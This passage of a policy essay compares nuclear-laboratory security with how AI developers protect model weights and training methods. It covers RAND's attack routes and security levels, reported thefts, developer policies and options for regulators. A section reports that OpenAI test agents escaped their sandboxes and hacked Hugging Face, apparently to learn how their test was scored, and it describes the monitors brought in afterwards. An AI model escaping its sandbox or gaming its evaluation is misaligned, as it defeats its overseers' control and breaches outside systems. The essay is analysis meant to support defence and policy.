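For 16 months, from June 2006 to September 2007, Los Alamos had its new operator while UC still ran Livermore. This could have been a natural experiment, but the best-known evidence from Los Alamos in that period concerns stolen documents and the evidence from Livermore concerns guards, so it doesn't show which laboratory was more secure.

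Serious failures are also too rare to judge a new operator simply by counting them. Suppose a site averages one every five years, and a new operator would halve that rate. Over ten years, the expected number would fall from two to one. If failures happen independently, an operator that improved nothing would still have a 41 per cent chance of one failure or none. An operator that halved the rate would have a 26 per cent chance of two or more, and would then look no better than its predecessor.

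The government usually replaces an operator after an unusually bad run. Some of that run may be bad luck, in which case the next few years will tend to look better even if the new operator does nothing useful. At Livermore the same effect may have worked in reverse, since its guards had been doing well shortly before the handover and had more room to get worse.

DOE's independent inspectors examine much the same topics at every site. Their ratings over many years before and after each change of operator would be better evidence than a list of scandals, but the ratings that have become public come from scattered years.

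## How the weights of frontier AI models are protected today

Like the operators of Los Alamos and Y-12, the companies that build the most capable AI models guard secrets that a foreign state might want to steal. Unlike those operators, they own what they guard and largely write their own security rules. Their secrets include each model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the methods for producing them. By December 2026 the companies had named many protective measures but published little evidence of which attackers these could stop.

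### Why a copy is enough

Training a model means adjusting billions of weights until together they represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training costs far more than running the finished model. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights would still need computers and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

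A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but anyone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of models whose weights were stolen.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, as with the documents copied at Los Alamos in 2006. The company has to notice the theft from its access logs or network traffic, and if those records are incomplete it may never find out. The weights of a leading model already filled terabytes in 2024, so a company that limits the speed of its outgoing connections has much longer to catch a thief. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days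 at 10 megabits a second.

Attackers can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation, and protecting the weights does not prevent it, because the attacker uses the model much as a customer would. The hidden reasoning that a model produces before it answers is especially useful for such training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

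### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights:

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A deliberate back door in a security product |
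| Avoiding the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking through equipment the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A company also has to defend against all the groups at once, because better passwords won't stop a bribed engineer.

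RAND divided attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class of attacker. It introduced each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack that the defence blocks. For example, if reading a computer's stray signals scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, shielding against it would start at SL4.

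SL3 is meant to stop attackers such as skilled hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Its measures include interfaces that let staff and programs use the weights but make them hard to copy. The step up to SL4 and SL5 brings in eight kinds of attack that are probably beyond the three weaker classes but feasible for the top one or two. SL5 has to withstand the largest operations that states can mount. For protection against such attackers, RAND suggested:

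- physical limits on how fast data can leave the devices or networks that hold weights
- new hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights
- completely isolated networks for training and research

RAND thought such measures might take about five years to develop and install. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. This is a serious problem for companies that sell access to their models online.

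Other steps were more urgent, and most were feasible within about a year. RAND wanted companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access, much as Los Alamos had moved its classified disks into central libraries. It also recommended programmes against insider threats, outside testers who imitate real attackers, and hardware that protects the weights even while a model is running. No developer had fully adopted these steps at the time.

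The scores behind the levels are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. Each score also describes a single operation. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64 per cent.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A developer's rivals also want to know how it trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover these methods, and noted that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the latest methods could therefore save years of work.

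A company can lock its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. An engineer can give one away in a chat at a conference. The researchers listed 44 ways to obtain such secrets and proposed five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker:

| Level | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Follow ordinary good practice, with little effect on daily work |
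| 3 | Classify its information formally, watch for insider threats, divide its networks and check its suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Work in isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, vet staff to government standards, and restrict researchers' travel and communications |

Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which resembles need-to-know at the nuclear sites. The top levels would change how a company operates and might need government help. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, but protecting the methods also requires protecting the weights adequately, because the weights can reveal some of the methods.

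OpenAI's work seems to have been far from compartmentalised. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone who could open the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and had concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories.

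### What thieves and intruders have taken

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked online and could not be recalled. It cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

More recent cases have involved documents, messages and code, as The Indian Express reported:

- In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.
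- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.
- In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the main code repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain weights.
- In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.
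- Later that month another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Anthropic's Slack channels, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

None of these five cases is known to have exposed weights, though a careful thief might leave no evidence and a company might not announce a theft it discovered. The cases support the view that a developer's methods are harder to contain than its weights. They also show that an intruder can now use one company's model to attack another company.

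### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep software from reaching outside systems. The agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and hacked companies.

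METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The agents were not trying to take OpenAI's weights, but a gap that lets an agent reach the internet could also let weights out. Like a dishonest employee, an agent with hacking skills starts inside the defences.

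OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists changes that suggest some of what had been missing. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It also had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that employees had often modified sandboxes without a security test. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

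Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run. The new requirements are fairly specific:

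- Code that a model writes must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox.
- A single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- Automated monitors must watch all training and testing in which the most capable models use tools.

The monitors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

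An alarm that takes an hour may be quick enough to interrupt a long hacking campaign, but a thief with a fast connection could copy out a terabyte in 13 minutes, before the alarm went off. Protecting weights therefore requires limits on outgoing data or automatic blocks as well as monitoring. OpenAI already restricts outgoing connections by default where its models run, but it has not published how much data could get through.

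### The developers' own policies

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including protections against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not do so in time, it would pause development.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that the company's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to improve its safeguards and its competitors did not. That may be true, but it also means that Anthropic's readiness to stop now depends partly on what its competitors do.

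The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and includes a procedure for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. The reviewers make this stronger than self-assessment alone, which failed to get cameras repaired at Y-12, but Anthropic still writes the reports they review.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level for its next model, Astra. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for the weights.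 Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work was still on hold.

OpenAI also judged whether Astra met the standard, and it can change the standard. By 18 August it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI's commitments give outsiders limited protection because it can revise them.

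### Public rules and the White House accord

California and the European Union set requirements for AI companies that go beyond the companies' own promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* aims to meet both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks, to meet the California law. The EU code also requires it to explain how OpenAI ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection", but lets the company choose which measures to use.

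According to its framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, logs access and limits its rate. It also screens and monitors staff, and hires outsiders to test its defences. The framework does not specify how many people can reach the weights, how fast data can leave, or which class of attacker the measures should stop. OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year, and must draw up a plan to correct any violation of the EU code that it finds.

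The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for reviewing leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers:

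1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Its controls respond to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and none of the four layers specifically covers weight theft. A company could satisfy its auditor that its agents stay in their sandboxes while an employee copies the weights.

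The audits have also barely begun. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) called the accord's auditing arrangements a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

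The main rules differ in how precise they are and in who checks them:

| Rule | What it sets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | A roadmap and risk reports | Anthropic, with external reviewers |
| OpenAI's requirements of August 2026 | Specific measures for isolation and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's framework for California and the EU | A published account of its protections, many of them named | OpenAI, with outside audits of some controls |
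| White House accord | Controls on what models do, with few details | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

### What level the developers have reached

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures meant to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers, which is roughly the goal of RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). Anthropic did not claim that the measures would stop a state, and it conceded that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

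OpenAI's security is harder to classify because the company lists its measures without naming the attackers they are meant to stop. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch asked the company to name those attackers. It also asked OpenAI to report its security incidents, which the company had declined to do in the past. OpenAI has since been more open, at least about the Hugging Face attack.

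OpenAI also has certificates under two widely used standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The certificates are evidence that a company runs an orderly security programme, but neither standard tests whether the company could keep out a determined intelligence service. A realistic attack by outside experts would reveal more. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Cathedral, the firm that had claimed to have broken into Anthropic the month before, would test OpenAI's defences using OpenAI's models.

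## Replacing the operator or prescribing the protection of model weights

If the US government found an AI developer guarding its model weights badly, it could try to put someone else in charge, as it did at Los Alamos, or it could tell the developer how to protect them and check that it complied. Replacement works only if the government owns the asset, has a capable rival available and has time to wait. The government does not own the weights of the leading commercial models, so a closer precedent is the programme under which private firms hold government secrets on their own premises.

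### How long replacement takes

The government took about three years to replace each operator of Los Alamos, but Y-12's guard company was out within about two months:

| Contractor replaced | Starting point | Contractor out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC at Los Alamos | Decision to seek bids, April 2003 | June 2006 | 37 months |
| LANS at Los Alamos | Decision to seek bids, December 2015 | November 2018 | 35 months |
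| Guard company at Y-12 | Intrusion, July 2012 | About September 2012 | About 2 months |

Replacing an operator could take less than three years. In both Los Alamos cases, NNSA issued its final request for bids about two years after the decision, and the new operator took over about a year later. Some of that delay was a choice. For example, officials let UC serve out its contract. A government in a hurry might finish in a year, but it might also take much longer. CNS was still running Y-12 in 2026, five years after NNSA first chose its successor.

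Replacing the guard contractor was faster because NNSA did not have to hold a competition. It put the guards under B&W Y-12, which was already at the plant. A company that guards a data centre might be replaced the same way, but the developer that trains the model could not be.

At the rate of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall to about a twenty-third of its starting level in the three years before a new operator arrived. A rival could then match the badly guarded model much more cheaply, and a thief would have less reason to steal it, so the change would mostly protect later models.

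### A company that owns its model

NNSA could replace LANS because LANS had only a contract. An AI company, by contrast, owns its weights and code and employs its researchers directly. The Mint opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* traces this difference to how the two technologies began, since the government started and oversaw the atomic bomb project, while private companies started, funded and built AI.

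The government could stop buying from a careless developer, but the developer would keep its weights and could still sell access to others. The government would have to acquire the company or the model before it could dismiss the managers as an owner can, and the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, roughly a thousand times the cost of running Los Alamos in Triad's first year. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. The government would inherit those commitments if it bought the company.

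If the government owned a model, it could hire a developer to run it and later replace that developer. This is most likely to happen at the weapons laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are already bringing decades of archived scientific data into their AI work. If Triad trained a model on such data, the weights would probably belong to the government, like most of the records Triad produces, and would pass to the next operator.

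Even under public ownership, a replacement operator would be hard to find. Few companies could run a leading model, and they compete with one another, so a new operator would learn its competitor's methods. During the handover, two organisations would have access to the weights, for six months if it took as long as the handover to LANS. Researchers who disliked the new operator could join another developer and take their knowledge with them, whereas weapons designers have far fewer places to go.

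### How private firms hold state secrets

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) began in 1993, when a presidential order combined federal agencies' separate schemes for their contractors. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) explains how it works. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, grants a facility clearance to a firm it judges fit to see classified information. The firm then sets up a security programme that follows a federal manual and includes measures against insider threats. DCSA's inspectors generally have to review the firm every 12 or 18 months. They rate its security and set a timetable for correcting faults. For certain faults, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

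The firm owns its buildings and chooses its own managers, so the government cannot replace it the way it replaced LANS. But as Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a firm that loses its clearance can no longer handle classified work. Employees who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison.

Much of the manual is prescriptive. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this made it easier to understand and follow. Other people they interviewed thought such rules were too rigid to suit different workplaces, or warned that firms would meet the requirements and assume that made them secure. Small firms often have no security staff to manage the rules, and some avoid defence work as a result.

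### What the inspectors find

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. At that pace it would reach each facility about once every 2.7 years. About 40 per cent of the facilities keep no classified material on site, so the shortfall is less alarming than it sounds, but it is an old problem. In 2023 DCSA said it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 per cent of the industry as the rules required. Its preferred solution was to add 436 inspectors and managers over several years. By September 2025 the Pentagon office above it had adopted none of its proposals and complained that DCSA had supplied too little data to justify them.

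DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. They had an interest in saying so, since they wanted more staff, but participants in 10 of GAO's 12 focus groups of regional staff also thought delays increased the risk.

In fiscal 2025 DCSA recorded 815 security violations, meaning incidents that could reasonably have led to the loss or compromise of classified information. Firms reported most of these themselves, typically after classified information turned up on an unclassified computer system. By September the firms and DCSA had closed about 70 per cent of the cases. Inspectors also had 1,032 vulnerabilities still open. The most common involved firms' procedures (22 per cent), training (20 per cent) and decisions about who could see classified information (16 per cent).

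These numbers do not measure how well NISP protects secrets, because they include spills that firms reported as the programme requires and omit thefts that firms never noticed. Mitch and colleagues compared NISP with security rules for industries such as chemicals, electricity and health care, but had too little public data to say which approach provided the most security.

Working from home can also undermine the controls. In March 2026 Leonard Moss, an industry member of the programme's advisory committee, NISPPAC, warned that contractors were increasingly using portable kits to reach a secret government network from home (NISPPAC 2026). Even a firm that guards its own vault room well may have little idea who can see an employee's screen at home.

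### Extending the approach to AI developers

NISP would not automatically cover a commercial model's weights, because it protects information that the government has classified. A firm can also leave the programme by giving up classified work, which would cost a developer with mostly private customers relatively little. Mitch and colleagues outlined three other arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Who must comply | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
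|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and attack teams | Suspending training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate |

Only the first option would cover every developer of a high-risk model, and it would need a new law from Congress. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government teams run test attacks on their systems. The power to suspend training is the closest the government could come to dismissing a private owner, since it would stop the work without removing the owner.

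The case for outside checks is strong. The Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own compliance with a separate set of computer security rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of these contractors and found that some had not introduced multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

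### One developer, four remedies

Suppose a developer keeps 40 full copies of an unreleased model's weights on research clusters, test servers and backups, and 600 employees can read them, but the work requires only five copies and 50 people with access. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights each year, independently of the others, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent with 600 people and 0.5 per cent with 50. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how cutting access reduces the risk of theft even when nearly every employee is honest.

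The government could replace the operator only if it owned the weights. The new operator would arrive in perhaps one to three years and, if it followed the practice at Los Alamos, would hire nearly all of the same 600 people. It could delete 35 copies and withdraw access from 550 people within days, but so could the old operator. UC had already made most of the cut in classified disks at Los Alamos before LANS took over. Replacement would be more useful if the old managers refused to act or hid the extra copies.

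A regulator could set a fixed rule giving the developer 30 days to cut down to five copies of the weights and 50 people with access to them. Inspectors could check storage records and access lists. Most of the other 550 people could probably keep working, because RAND found that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. The developer might argue that a backup, a compressed version or a snapshot from the middle of training does not count as a copy, so the rule would have to include them all. Y-12 used a similar loophole when it avoided a 24-hour repair rule by giving its cameras a lower priority.

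Mitch and colleagues suggested fines of $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to apply core controls. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $10 million in less than five hours. For critical violations, they gave the example of a $10 million fine plus $5 million a day, with total fines capped at a share of yearly revenue such as 2 per cent. The same company would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. A fine that large would get managers' attention, but it would also tempt them to keep quiet about copies the inspectors had missed. The regulator could reduce that temptation by setting lower fines for faults that the developer reports itself, as Triad's contract allows.

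Employees at Los Alamos ignored thorough rules in 2000, so a regulator would also want independent testers to check what happens in practice. They could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to send a dummy file as large as the weights out of the company. They could also search for forgotten copies of the weights. If the developer claims to have only five copies but has overlooked ten more, and the testers have a 30 per cent chance of finding each overlooked copy, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one and disproving the claim. But they would miss seven on average, so the developer would still have to search its own systems thoroughly.

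A fixed limit is the most direct remedy for this fault, provided that someone tests whether the developer has met it. Fines are useful mainly if the developer delays. Replacing the whole operator to get some files deleted would be disproportionate.

### Government-run and government-secured AI

Some proposals would give the government a much larger role. In a 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (cited in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that requiring more openness from developers would not address the security threat, and that the government should treat developers as strategic national assets. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass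 destruction that a few very rich men should not control.

Other proposals would leave the companies privately owned. The think tank IFP published a plan for a national effort to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Mitch and colleagues suggested smaller, voluntary help, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and giving developers access to government red teams and staff vetting. These measures would help companies that want better security but would not require the others to improve.

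The government could also acquire a veto without buying a whole company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for "golden shares", which would let the government block a company's decisions when public safety was at risk. The article in Common Dreams proposes licences, independent testing and a legal power to halt dangerous work instead. A veto could stop a release, but it would not reduce the number of people who can read the weights unless officials also knew which measures to ask for.

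Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution, most recently AI, brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety. Mitch and colleagues have a narrower worry that strict security rules, even without public ownership, could shut out small companies and slow American developers while competitors in countries such as China continued without such rules.

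The nuclear record is another reason to doubt that public ownership is enough. The government owned everything worth stealing at Los Alamos and Y-12, yet its overseers still missed serious faults. An agency that took over an AI company would need staff who understood the company's computers well enough to notice when something was wrong, and it would be competing with the remaining AI companies to hire them.

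### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A security fault that exposes model weights needs a fast remedy because the weights can be copied quickly. Under the legal standards that Mitch and colleagues outlined, a developer might have 30 days to correct a critical fault. In that time, a 10-gigabit connection could send out a terabyte more than 3,000 times. A regulator would therefore want the developer to block outgoing data at once and make the permanent repair later. Clean-up can't recover secrets that have already leaked, but some of it is much easier with files than with physical parts. A developer can delete surplus copies of its weights in an afternoon, while Los Alamos took about a year to destroy nearly 30,000 classified weapon parts.

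A commercial model also has to serve customers. Plutonium can stay in a vault for years, but a popular model runs on many servers at once, and its users reach it over the internet. The five-copy limit in the example might suit an unreleased model but would make a public service impossible. After release, the rules would have to control which computers may hold the weights and what staff can do on those computers. The completely isolated networks RAND suggests would work for research but not for a product that anyone can use online. Gibbons quotes two experts who object more broadly that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful AI model. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a customer from misusing the model.

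A developer would also suffer more from a shutdown than UC did in 2004. The government covered most of the cost of halting Los Alamos, and no rival laboratory could take its customers. An AI company that stopped work for several months might never win its customers back, so a regulator may hesitate to order a shutdown, its strongest power.

Rules about AI can go out of date quickly. Government reviewers found in 2020 that officials had not updated their computer security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants thought it no longer applied to them. The AI standards that Mitch and colleagues sketched could go out of date faster, because they sort models by the amount of computing used in training. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need protection against hostile states. If the computing needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months,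 a developer could match such a model after three years with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That would put the new model in the middle tier, which requires yearly audits and only baseline controls. After less than seven years, an equally capable model would fall into the lowest tier, where developers certify their own compliance.

The past rate may not continue, and officials could keep lowering the thresholds. They could instead base the rules on what a model can do, which would not drift in this way. But then someone would have to test each model to learn how well to guard it, and the weights would need protection during the tests.
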